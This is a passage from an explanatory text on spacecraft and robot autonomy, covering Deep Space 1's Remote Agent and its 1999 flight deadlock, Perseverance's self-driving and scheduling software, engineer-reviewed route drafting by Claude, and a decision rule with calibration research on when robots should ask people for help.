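so that the spacecraft never turns while thrusting. The engine must also be on standby immediately before s and immediately after e. Finally, thrusting takes 2,416 watts, and at every moment the total power of all activities must stay below what the solar panels are due to supply. If the total is too high, the planner may have to add a new requirement, for instance that an instrument be off during that period. This is one reason why the planner chooses actions and schedules them together. Giving power to one activity can create the need for another action.

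The planner searches for a plan one choice at a time. When no choice satisfies the rules, it goes back to the most recent choice and tries a different one. Rules of thumb written by the programmers determine which options it tries first. It can also leave out low-priority goals that do not fit, such as pictures of some asteroids when there is no time for all of them.

The times in the finished plan can be ranges. If a turn takes ten minutes longer than expected, the engine can start ten minutes later and the plan is still valid, as long as every time stays within its range. A timed sequence has no such slack unless someone writes it in.

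All this was slow on a 20 MHz processor that was also running other software. Bernard and colleagues report that the plans contained only 15 to 25 activities, along with 90 to 134 constraints, and that each took 50 to 90 minutes to produce. The planner had to schedule time for making the next plan. It was far too slow to handle a fault that needed a response within seconds.

### The executive

The executive, the part of the Remote Agent that carried out the plan, made the faster decisions. A plan entry such as "take navigation pictures" was too general for the camera to act on, so the executive broke it down into individual commands. It did this only when the entry was due to be carried out, because the right commands could depend on the state of the spacecraft. For example, if the engine was on standby, the executive set the thrust, waited for confirmation and then changed the way the spacecraft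 controlled its direction. If the engine was already running, the executive only had to send a single command to change the thrust.

The executive also treats many instructions as conditions to maintain. The camera has to stay on while it is taking pictures, so the executive locks the property "camera on". If readings indicate that the camera is off, the executive interrupts the activities that depend on it and tries to switch it back on. A simple timed sequence would send the "on" command once and move to the next command.

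This resembles the reactive control of a vacuum cleaner, except that the plan determines which conditions the executive maintains and for how long. The planner can look days ahead but takes an hour to produce a plan, so it makes sense to combine it with an executive that responds quickly but looks ahead very little.

### Diagnosis with Livingstone

The executive requires information about the state of the equipment, but sensor readings alone are not enough because sensors can fail too. Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis program, infers that state by combining the readings with the commands the executive has sent and a model of the hardware.

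The model lists the possible modes of each component. A switch, for instance, can be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or in an unknown state. For each mode, the model describes what should follow in simple terms such as "current" or "no current". Livingstone looks for the most likely combination of modes, one for each component, whose predicted effects are consistent with the sensor readings.

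Livingstone cannot try every combination of modes. The model's twelve switches alone have seven modes each, which allows 7¹², or about 14 billion, combinations. Livingstone starts with the most likely combination and uses each contradiction to narrow the search. If the readings rule out two particular modes occurring together, it can skip every combination that contains both.

Suppose the executive has switched a device off, but the switch's sensor still reads "on" while a second sensor detects no current. The switch sensor may have failed, or the switch may be stuck on and the current sensor may have failed. If each failure had an independent chance of one in a thousand, the single failure would be about a thousand times more likely than the pair. JPL's news release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares the problem to a warning light in a car, which may mean that the engine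 is faulty or only that its sensor is.

Livingstone uses the same model to find repairs. It searches for the least demanding way to reach a state that meets the executive's requirements, and recommends the first action. A repair can harm other parts of the spacecraft, so the search has to cover more than the broken part. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that aimed the engine shared an electronics board with the one that turned the solar panels. Resetting the board to fix the engine mechanism would briefly disable the one for the panels.

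Engineers can't list every way a component might break, so each component's model includes an unknown mode for behaviour that fits none of its other modes. Livingstone can then infer that something has failed without having a description of the failure. This lets the system handle somewhat more faults than the designers listed, although the choice of repairs still depends on the model.

### A camera switch that would not turn off

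The experimenters couldn't count on a real fault occurring during the test, so they fed the Remote Agent false readings. One set made the camera's power switch appear stuck.

1. The plan called for the camera to be off after a session of navigation pictures. The executive issued the command. (The command did not go to the real switch, which stayed on.)
2. Livingstone predicted from the command and its model that the readings would change to "off". They still indicated "on".
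3. Livingstone inferred that the switch had not moved, and recommended another attempt. Repeated attempts made no difference, and Livingstone eventually classified the switch as permanently stuck.
4. With no repairs left to try, the executive ended the activity as a failure. It also discarded the rest of the plan, because later activities might have depended on the camera being off. It then put the spacecraft into a standby condition.
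5. The executive sent the planner the current state of the spacecraft, including the stuck switch. The planner produced a new plan for the remaining goals with the camera left on, and the executive began to carry it out.

If the switch had moved on the second attempt, the response would have ended at step 3 and the original plan would have continued, because its flexible times left room for small repairs. Bernard and colleagues describe two loops of fault protection, a fast one between the executive and Livingstone and a slower one that includes the planner. After an ordinary safing, people on the ground do the slower loop's work.

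The imaginary fault was mild, since the spacecraft could still do nearly everything it had to do. It was also convenient, because the mission's managers had decided in March that the experiment must not switch the camera off. They were worried about the effect on the camera's temperature. The team kept the fault in place for the whole run, which ensured that the camera stayed on.

### How the team designed the test

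The Remote Agent could take over gradually. Bernard and colleagues list six levels of autonomy. At level 1, people send commands that bypass the executive, and at level 2 the executive runs a traditional sequence. At level 3 it carries out a plan made on the ground. At level 4 the on-board planner checks such a plan, and at level 5 it fills in missing parts. At level 6 people supply only goals. These levels describe how people and the spacecraft divide the planning, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's upper levels describe who has to approve an action.

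The team originally planned two runs. The first, a cautious twelve-hour run, would use a plan from the ground and not use the engine. The second would last six days and include on-board planning and about four days of thrust. In March 1999 the managers limited the thrust to twelve hours so that the probe would meet its asteroid, and the team replaced the six-day run with a two-day one. Then the safe-mode incident in May used up much of the time set aside for the experiment, and the managers agreed to skip the twelve-hour run and start with on-board planning.

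The team could give the Remote Agent wide authority because they could easily take back control. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection software, would shut it down. In the terms used for weapons, both people and a simpler program were on the loop. The team set the Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower than those of the ordinary software so that it would have the first chance to deal with a fault. If it took too long, the ordinary software would stop it and handle the fault instead.

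### Monday to Friday

The two-day run began on the morning of Monday 17 May, and the planner surprised the ground team almost immediately. It was searching in a different order from the one it had followed in a ground test the day before, and was reversing its choices much more often. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Nayak and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes to its goals. That seems fair, but the episode also shows how hard it was for people to tell from the planner's behaviour whether anything was wrong.

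The run then went well for most of a day. The Remote Agent responded to the stuck switch, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids and started the engine. At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the program had not turned the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was working normally and the program was still running, but it had stopped carrying out the plan.

The spacecraft sent a stream of status messages, called telemetry, that included one for each significant event, so the team could rule out a deliberate abandonment of the plan or the loss of a single command. The executive still accepted simple commands from the ground, which the team used to gather more information before ending the run. By late afternoon they had found the cause.

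### The deadlock

The executive consisted of several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. Two of them kept in step by exchanging signals. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, show that one of the threads repeated four steps:

1. Check whether any signal has arrived since the last check.
2. If not, sleep until one arrives.
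3. Record the number of signals so far.
4. Send a signal to the other thread, and return to step 1.

The error occurred when a signal arrived between steps 1 and 2. The thread had just checked for a signal and detected none, so it went to sleep even though the signal had since arrived. The other thread was waiting for the signal in step 4, which the sleeping thread could not send. Each would have waited for the other forever, which programmers call deadlock. The fix is to make steps 1 and 2 a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads can't interrupt.

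The dangerous interval was so short that the fault had not appeared in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Ordinary tests are poor at finding such faults because nobody controls exactly how the threads interleave. A model checker is a program that examines every possible interleaving in a simplified model of the software. Havelund and colleagues had applied one to another part of the executive in 1997 and found five errors, one of which had exactly the same form as the later deadlock. After that study ended, programmers wrote the code that would fail in flight, and nobody checked it in the same way.

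The same researchers tested their method again in the week of the failure. They obtained the source code on Friday, without being told where the fault was, and gave themselves until Monday to find it. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model of those lines, and by Sunday their checker had found the deadlock. The people who read the code deserve much of the credit, because they recognised the pattern from 1997. The checker proved that the fault they suspected could happen.

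Meanwhile, the flight team had written a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because there was too little time to test it. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in a short run. The team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight, in about ten hours, and ran it on Friday 21 May with the faulty code still in place.

The deadlock did not recur, but a different problem appeared. A message about the state of the engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so Livingstone's estimate no longer matched the engine's actual state, and the executive stopped the engine's start-up. The mismatch was harmless, and the rest of the scenario continued. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*, a mission log, explains that the test did not need Friday's thrust because the Remote Agent had run the engine earlier in the week.

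### What "100% of objectives" measured

The team estimated that the first run had met 70% of its objectives, and the second met the other 30%. According to JPL, the Remote Agent also devised the correct response to all four simulated faults. Besides the camera switch, these were a failed sensor, a device that stopped communicating, and a thruster that would not fire. In the thruster test, Livingstone could not determine which of two valves was stuck, but this didn't matter because one change of control mode would work around either fault.

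The objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board, rejecting a goal that could not be met, and making a new plan after a failure. Each had to succeed only once. The result is good evidence that the parts could work together on a real spacecraft, which nobody had shown before, but much weaker evidence of reliability. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998), which set out the design, lists highly reliable operation over extended periods as one of the requirements. The two runs totalled about 26 hours of working operation, with one deadlock and one lost message.

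The team had also chosen the faults in advance and arranged the two-day scenario to avoid combinations of constraints the planner was known to fail on. Even so, their analysis showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of the points at which it might have to start planning. They prepared procedures for people to follow if that happened.

### The five functions of deliberation

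Planning was the most novel part of the Remote Agent, but it would have been of little use alone. Ingrand and Ghallab's survey *Deliberation for autonomous robots* distinguishes five deliberation functions: planning, acting, monitoring, observing and learning. The first two correspond closely to the Remote Agent's planner and executive, since acting here includes working out how to perform each step of a plan.

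Monitoring means comparing what happens with what should happen, and responding to any difference. The executive and Livingstone shared this work. For the camera switch, Livingstone detected the mismatch and looked for its cause, and the executive determined that the plan had failed.

Observing means recognizing states and events from sensor data, and includes choosing what to sense. The Remote Agent did this in a limited way. Separate monitoring programs turned raw readings into categories such as "high" or "low", and Livingstone inferred states that no sensor measured directly. The planner also arranged for the camera to photograph asteroids, but the navigation software, which needed the pictures, chose the asteroids and interpreted the images.

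The Remote Agent did not learn from experience. Livingstone continually updated its estimate of the spacecraft's condition, but no part of the program revised its models or improved its methods. If the spacecraft regularly took longer to turn than the model predicted, a person would have to correct the model. The program could still reason about situations it had never encountered, which supports Albus's view that a system can be intelligent without learning.

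*Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of deliberation in robots, also lists goal reasoning, in which a machine considers whether its goals still make sense and whether to change them. The Remote Agent did little of this. It could drop a picture that did not fit into the schedule, but it did not set the priorities it used.

### What people still did

The Remote Agent had a wide choice of how to meet its goals but almost no choice of the goals themselves. People supplied the two main goals and could change them during a run. They also set the limit on thrust and could end the experiment. The navigation software generated some more detailed goals on board, such as which asteroids to photograph, but only to do the navigation that people had requested.

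The team monitored the experiment around the clock, except when the spacecraft had turned to take pictures and could not communicate. Most owners watch a robot vacuum cleaner less closely, so judged by actual supervision, the Remote Agent was less autonomous than a far simpler machine. The team supervised it closely more because the software was new and the spacecraft was valuable than because it constantly needed help.

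| Question | Timed command sequence | Remote Agent in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it, and when? | The ground team, which takes over after most serious faults | The project team, around the clock when contact was possible |
| What variation does it cope with? | What its writers allowed for | Delays, changed goals, and faults that its models could handle |
| Who deliberates? | People, before sending the sequence | The machine, with models that people wrote; people after the deadlock |
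| Which decisions stay with people? | Nearly all, including the timing of each action | The main goals, the limits on engine and camera, and when to stop |

A timed sequence with an "engine off" command at the right moment would have turned the engine off. The Remote Agent failed to do so because the deadlock had stopped the software that carried out its flexible plans. It could not repair itself because Livingstone's models described the spacecraft's hardware, not the executive's program. Any program with several threads can deadlock, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. But on-board planning required more complicated software, which could fail in ways that a simple list of commands could not.

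It also became harder to say in advance what the spacecraft would do. Bernard and colleagues argue that people can predict the Remote Agent's behaviour within limits, as they can with conventional fault protection. But they concede in the same report that no method yet existed for characterising its behaviour in new situations, so they could not easily specify the limits within which it was sure to act correctly. In the two-day scenario, a fault could have forced a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. The team worked out the 25 times at which the form of the plan would change, tested 88 starting points at or around them, and found two more bugs.

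## The Perseverance rover: decisions split between Mars and Earth

NASA's Perseverance rover landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021 and has worked there for more than five years, far longer than the roughly 26 hours that the Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1. The rover's software steers it around rocks, picks some of its scientific targets and rearranges its schedule when work runs early or late. People on Earth make most of the other decisions. In December 2025 they let a language model draft two of the rover's routes, but the model had no authority to move the rover.

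### Why nobody steers the rover directly

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). In December 2025 it took about twenty minutes. If a camera had photographed a dangerous rock in the rover's path then, the picture would have taken twenty minutes to reach Earth, and a command to stop would have taken another twenty to get back. The rover covers about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, so it would have driven about 62 metres in the meantime.

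The rover's 246-metre drive on 10 December took two and a half hours. If a cautious driver had moved it one metre at a time and waited for a new picture after each move, at forty minutes a metre, the drive would have taken nearly a week of continuous contact.

The delay also means that nobody can watch a drive and veto it. People have to make each decision beforehand or leave it to the rover. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover 'Takes the Wheel'* (2021) describes the usual routine. Specialists study satellite images, sometimes through 3D glasses, and plan a route and a list of activities. Once the team approves the plan, they send the instructions, and the rover carries them out the next day.

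The work divides as follows.

| Matter | What people on Earth decide | What the rover's software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Science goals | Which places and questions deserve the time | Nothing |
| Driving | The general route, the waypoints and the areas to avoid | The path between waypoints |
| Rock targets | Targets in pictures they have received, and what the software should look for | Particular targets near the rover, when nobody on Earth has seen them yet |
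| The day's schedule | The activities, their constraints, and which are optional | When each one starts, when to heat equipment and when to sleep |

A waypoint is a fixed location on the route where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, but that still leaves a lot of ground for the rover to navigate by itself.

### How AutoNav chooses a path

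AutoNav, the rover's self-driving program, takes pictures with a pair of cameras while the rover is driving. It combines them into a three-dimensional map, looks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead, and chooses a path around them. A second computer processes the images so the rover can keep driving. Sojourner, the first Mars rover, had to stop every 13 centimetres.

To judge a path, AutoNav has to predict where the wheels will end up, which is uncertain because wheels slip, especially on slopes. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rover stores a table of how much slip to expect at each angle of tilt. AutoNav uses the table to draw a box around all the positions a wheel could reach after a short move, usually about a metre. It then checks, among other things, whether a wheel inside its box could drop too far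 and whether the ground could touch the rover's belly. More expected slip makes the boxes larger and therefore more likely to contain a rock, so AutoNav may reject a gap on a slope that it would accept on flat ground.

The rover also runs a separate safety check, which compares its measured tilt with a fixed limit eight times a second, whatever AutoNav predicted. If AutoNav can't find an acceptable path, the rover stops, and people on Earth have to work out what to do.

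In the summer of 2023 the rover crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) gives the straight-line route as 520 metres, including two stops at boulders that interested the scientists. The rover drove 759 metres. Much of the difference came from going around rocks that didn't show up in the orbital images used to plan the route. People on Earth could choose a general direction, but they didn't have the information to plan the details.

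AutoNav also has to allow for errors in its own position. The rover estimates how far it has moved by comparing successive pictures, and small errors add up over a long drive. The program compensates by enlarging the areas it must avoid and shrinking those it may use. Suppose people have marked a safe corridor g metres wide, and the rover's position could be wrong by u metres to either side. The width it can rely on is

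g − 2u.

A 12-metre corridor shrinks to 8 metres when the uncertainty u is 2 metres, and disappears when u is 6 metres, even before allowing for the width of the rover. On a long enough drive, the uncertainty rules out every path and the rover stops, although the ground ahead may be safe.

The rover can now reduce this uncertainty by itself. In February 2026 it used a process called global localization, matching pictures of its surroundings to an orbital map stored on board, and corrected its estimate of its position. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computer doing the matching has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only when two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. On the first full attempt, one run failed and the next two agreed. The correction reduces the uncertainty to that of the orbital map, typically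 a metre or two, and could allow drives of over a kilometre.

### What the driving figures count

AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year, which is nearly two Earth years (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*). The previous record was 2.4 kilometres, which the Opportunity rover's software evaluated over 14 years. Perseverance's longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, which must have taken at least three days because its longest drive in one day was then 347.7 metres.

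On 11 October 2026 the rover's total reached 45.22 kilometres, breaking Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that AutoNav evaluated more than 90% of that distance. The one-day record is 411.7 metres, set in June 2025, and the rover steered itself for 403 of those metres.

The figure of over 90% for evaluated driving includes three of the rover's driving modes, and only in the main autonomous mode does the rover map the ground and steer around hazards. In a guarded mode, it maps the ground but stops at a hazard. In the third, it maps the ground while following a path from Earth but does not use the map to change course.

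By September 2024, the rover had steered itself for about 75% of its total distance. For another 15%, it had mapped the ground while following a path it was given. Maimone and colleagues report almost the same self-steered share, 75%, up to December 2025. This share is the better measure of how often the rover chose its own path, and it is very high. But even when it steered itself, the rover drove between waypoints that people had chosen and kept out of areas they had marked.

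### Two months without AutoNav

In March 2024 the rover reached ground where AutoNav could no longer find safe paths over long distances. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see safe ground in the rover's pictures. Those 35 drives averaged 43 metres a day, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav.

The ground was difficult, but the program's settings were also strict. AutoNav could not plan a path that tilted the rover by more than 16 degrees, a limit engineers had based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. They raised it to 20 degrees in April and to 24 in August, after thousands of simulated drives. They also reduced the clearance required under the rover's belly from 25 centimetres to 20. The separate check on measured tilt stayed at 25 degrees.

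The rover had been held back partly because engineers had ruled out slopes that it could already climb with the same wheels and motors. They could safely relax the limit only because they had learned more about what the rover could do. Even with the new settings, several later drives ended early when the wheels slipped too much on loose, steep ground.

People sometimes have to relax a safeguard for a particular stretch of ground. In late 2024 the rover crossed ground so featureless that its software often couldn't match one picture with the next, and two drives stopped early. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful match every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for that distance without making progress. AutoNav could not make this judgement,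 which depended on the rover's design and the risk the team would accept.

### Choosing rocks with AEGIS

Scientists usually choose what the rover examines by looking at pictures it has sent. After a long drive this causes a delay, since the pictures have to reach Earth and new commands have to come back. A program called AEGIS can choose targets straight away for SuperCam, a set of instruments that analyses the chemistry and minerals of rocks from a distance.

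AEGIS searches a wide-angle picture for rocks and exposed bedrock. It measures visible properties such as size and brightness, ranks the candidates by criteria scientists set in advance, and points SuperCam at the best one. It can do this during or just after a long drive.

The scientists choose the kind of target, and AEGIS picks a rock that fits. AEGIS doesn't need to understand why a pale rock might be more interesting than a dark one. A poor choice wastes some time and energy, but the scientists can still pick another target when the pictures arrive, so this is a good decision to hand over.

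### How the On Board Planner rearranges the day

For more than two years after landing, the rover started each activity at a time people had set in advance. The length of an activity on Mars and the temperature of the equipment are hard to predict, so planners allowed extra time and energy. If an activity finished early, the rover often sat idle until the next one was due. Since 5 October 2023, the rover has set these times itself, using its On Board Planner.

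People still supply the activities and their constraints. The planner works out when each can start, given the time, energy and data storage available. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, when one ends early or late by more than a set amount, and about once an hour while the rover is awake.

Suppose the rover is due to take pictures from 10:00 to 11:00 and then use its arm, but it finishes the pictures at 10:40. Under the old system, it would have waited until 11:00. The On Board Planner can start the arm work early, after checking that the motors will be warm enough, because using them cold can damage them. Heating takes longer early in the day, when the air is colder, but two activities that use the same equipment can share the heating. If the arm work can't start early, the planner may put the rover to sleep, because being awake uses more power than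 the rover generates.

If the pictures run late, the planner can delay the arm work as long as the arm work's constraints allow it. Some activities can't start much later than planned. A drive, for example, may have a latest safe start time, so people can set a time when the rover must stop taking pictures, even if it hasn't finished.

To save computing time, Perseverance's planner places activities one after another and never moves one it has already placed to fit in a later one, whereas the planner on Deep Space 1 reversed earlier choices when it ran into trouble. A later activity can therefore be left out even though a different arrangement would have had room for both, so people need to know the order in which the planner works. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes scheduling software on the ground that has the same core algorithm, which the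 team can use to predict what the rover will do with a given plan.

The developers gave up some performance elsewhere to keep the program manageable. While the planner is calculating, it can't change activities that are about to start. The team had a method for adjusting the length of this frozen period to suit each calculation, but left it out because the benefit didn't justify the extra code and testing (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). They also proved that the scheduler would always finish, tried the software briefly on Mars three times in mid-2023, and trained more than 150 staff before relying on it.

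By 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days and had made or revised a schedule 10,688 times, about 16 times a day. According to Chien, no fault had forced the team to return to the old system. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than Deep Space 1 could provide, although it comes from the planner's own developers.

The amount of extra science the planner has produced is harder to establish. Verma and colleagues predicted in 2023 that it could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some campaigns in 25% fewer days. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) reports a paper's finding that science productivity has risen by more than 10%. That figure can't confirm or refute the 2023 predictions because it measures something different.

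Chien gives a more specific measure, based on activities that people mark as optional, to run only if the rover has time and energy to spare. Over more than 300 Martian days, 96% of these ran successfully, which added about 7.7% to the activities that people had planned directly. The analysis was informal, and it leaves out what Chien considers the more valuable gain, the recharging days that the rover can skip when it finishes its work with more energy left. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also reports a significant fall in idle time. The gain is probably real, but its size depends on what counts as productivity.

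### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

AutoNav works only from the rover's own view of the ground and can't plan far ahead, so people normally choose the waypoints. In December 2025, engineers at JPL gave this job to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can also interpret images. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* describe the process, which ran entirely on Earth until the last step.

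1. The engineers gave Claude high-resolution pictures taken from orbit, data on the slope of the ground, and information they had gathered over years of driving the rover.
2. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the language that rover planners use.
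3. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover. It checked more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions, look for hazards and confirm that the commands would work with its software.
4. The engineers reviewed the route and made some changes.
5. They sent the commands to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The most informative change was at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, where the engineers divided the route more finely than Claude had. They had pictures taken from the ground, which Claude did not have, and these showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. Sand is a serious hazard for a rover. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in it in 2009 and never got free.

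Anthropic says that the routes needed only minor changes. It has an interest in saying so, but NASA's map of the second drive gives the claim some support by showing the rover's track very close to the planned route. This is still weak evidence about Claude's planning in general, because there were only two drives and the routes the rover followed included the engineers' corrections. On at least the second drive, the rover was also comparing possible paths as it went, so it could have avoided some hazards missed in planning.

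The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. Two drives would be too few to confirm that forecast, and the saving also depends on how much checking the routes still need.

### Did people plan any of it?

Some accounts suggest that people had no part in the decisions about Perseverance's AI-planned drives. The JPL release describes a safe route made "without the input of human route planners". Kuthunur's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* calls the drive "fully planned" by AI, without manual input. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* says that the rover travelled 456 metres without human control.

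These descriptions fit parts of the process. Claude produced the first draft of the waypoints, a job that people normally do. Nobody controlled the rover while it was moving, but that is true of every drive it makes. But people supplied the information for the plan, checked the result, changed the route at the corridor and decided to send the plan.

The release also says Claude used the same images and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude hadn't seen the ground-level pictures. The two statements agree if JPL meant only the orbital images and slope data. Otherwise, Anthropic's account seems more reliable on this point, because it is more specific and acknowledges a limitation of the company's own product.

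Business Today's *No humans, no joysticks* makes a different mistake. It says the new AI handled perception, localization and path planning throughout the drives. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, had described these as areas where generative AI showed promise for the future. During the 10 December drive, the rover's own software chose among paths. According to a NASA caption, planners use an animation of the drive to understand why the rover took one path over the others.

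### A planner without permission to drive

The robot vacuum cleaner shows that a machine can have a lot of autonomy with little intelligence. The December drives support the converse, that intelligence does not imply autonomy. Claude interpreted images of unfamiliar ground, devised a route that needed only small corrections, and wrote it in a form that the rover could use. But it could not make the rover move, which still required the engineers to act after the simulation.

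The chess program also supports this claim, but it can only suggest moves, so it may seem odd to say that it lacks autonomy. Claude drafted commands that a real rover could have carried out, but they first needed a person's approval. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this puts the choice of waypoints at about level 4 or 5, where the computer suggests and a person approves. The choice of path between waypoints is at level 7 or higher, since the rover acts first and people learn about it afterwards.

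Autonomy depends on the task, as Johnson and colleagues argue. Claude had autonomy in planning, because it drafted and revised a route without somebody directing each step, but not in driving the rover. Being able to plan a drive does not give a system the freedom to carry one out. Claude can have much more freedom in other work, such as writing software.

AutoNav may be better than Claude at what it does. It has some intelligence, since it predicts the results of its movements and copes with ground that nobody has seen up close. But its abilities are much narrower. It judges the shape of the ground and how much the wheels are likely to slip, and it can't decide where the rover should go or write a new kind of command. On these drives, AutoNav acted alone, while Claude had no permission to act despite its wider range of abilities.

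| Question | The rover's own software | Claude in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it, and when? | Nobody during a drive; people check the results later | Engineers, who reviewed each route before sending it |
| What variation does it cope with? | Rocks, slopes and slipping wheels within set limits; activities that run early or late | Different kinds of terrain, as far as orbital images and slope data show them |
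| Who deliberates? | The machine, about paths and times; people, about the general route and the day's activities | The model first, then the engineers |
| Which decisions stay with people? | The goals, the waypoints, the areas to avoid and the safety limits | Whether to use the route, and what to change |

The signal delay largely explains this arrangement. People can approve the waypoints without adding any signal delay, because they check the route before transmission, while the rover is waiting for its next instructions anyway. Checking each metre of the drive would add forty minutes per check, so the rover has to choose its own path between the waypoints.

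Engineers also check the two systems differently. They can test AutoNav in thousands of simulated drives, set its limits, and then let it make decisions that nobody reviews in advance. They checked each route that Claude planned. Checking each route requires less confidence in the planner, since a bad route does no harm if somebody catches it in time, but it takes staff time on every drive.

The protection a review gives depends partly on what the reviewers know that the planner doesn't. At the sandy corridor, the engineers had better pictures than Claude did. If Claude had received the same pictures, its draft might have needed no change there, and the review would have added less. The engineers would then depend more on the simulation and their own experience to find Claude's mistakes. They might also check less carefully after a long run of good routes, which is the complacency that Parasuraman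 and colleagues warn about. Some of the time that Claude saves in drafting may have to go into checking.

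## A household robot that asks when it is unsure

Engineers checked every route that Claude drafted for the Perseverance rover. Checking every action would be impractical for a household robot, because approving each cup it picked up could take its owner as much effort as clearing the table. But some requests do need a person's decision, and a robot can estimate which ones.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot should ask which one they mean, because the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. But most everyday instructions leave something out, and a robot that asked about every gap would be tiresome to live with.

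### When a question is worth the interruption

Decision theory gives a simple rule for this. Let p be the robot's chance of error if it acts alone, q the person's chance of error if the robot asks, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of interrupting. Acting alone costs pL on average, and asking costs c + qL. The robot should therefore ask when

(p − q)L > c.

Suppose an error takes 50 minutes of the owner's time to fix, a question takes 2 minutes, and the owner answers wrongly 2% of the time. If p is 0.10, the left side is 0.08 × 50 = 4, which is more than 2, so the robot asks. If p is 0.05, the left side is 1.5, so the robot acts without asking. The robot asks when p is above q + c/L, which is 0.06 here.

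The higher the stakes, the lower the value of p at which the robot should ask. If choosing the wrong bowl could wreck the kitchen and L is 1,000 minutes, the robot should ask whenever p is above 0.022. If the worst outcome is a spoon in the wrong drawer and L is 5 minutes, it should ask only when p is above 0.42. If the person is no better at the decision than the robot, asking is never worthwhile, however high the stakes. The same trade-off applies to driverless cars that can call a remote helper and coding agents that can question their users.

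How much an interruption disrupts someone also depends on its timing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues interrupted people working at a computer. They worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted in the middle of a task than at a natural break. If waiting for a break cut c from 2 minutes to half a minute, the line would fall from 0.06 to 0.03, and the robot that acted at p = 0.05 should now ask.

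### Why the robot's estimate of p matters

People can set L and c, but the robot has to estimate p, its chance of error. Its estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is wrong. For example, when a calibrated robot estimates a 5% chance of error, it is wrong about 5% of the time.

The rule fails when the robot is badly calibrated, whether it underestimates or overestimates its chance of error. Take 100 requests on which the true chance of error is 10%. A calibrated robot asks every time, which takes 200 minutes in interruptions and loses another 100 to the owner's two wrong answers. An overconfident robot that estimates its chance of error at 3% never asks, and its ten mistakes lose 500 minutes. If the true chance is 3% and the robot estimates 10%, it asks every time and loses 300 minutes, when acting alone would have lost 150.

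Overconfidence is the more dangerous fault, because a robot that wrongly considers a mistake unlikely will act without asking. It is also common in language models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and found all of them overconfident. Their calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. Even the smallest error is twice the 0.06 that separates asking from acting in the example. Forecasting is harder than choosing a bowl, and newer models exist, so these figures don't apply directly to a kitchen robot.

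Longer reasoning made calibration worse in that test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Its theory predicts that ordinary training on text tends to produce calibrated answers, but later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can break the calibration. A model can therefore become more capable while its confidence becomes a worse guide to its errors.

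### KnowNo, step by step

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduce KnowNo, a method for using a language model's confidence without assuming it is accurate. KnowNo applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to work out how many options a program must keep to include the right one at a chosen rate.

1. People collect example requests and label the right action for each. These examples are the calibration set.
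2. For each example, a language model reads a description of the scene and the request, and writes four different candidate actions. The program adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five.
3. The program asks the model for the letter of the right option, and treats the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option.
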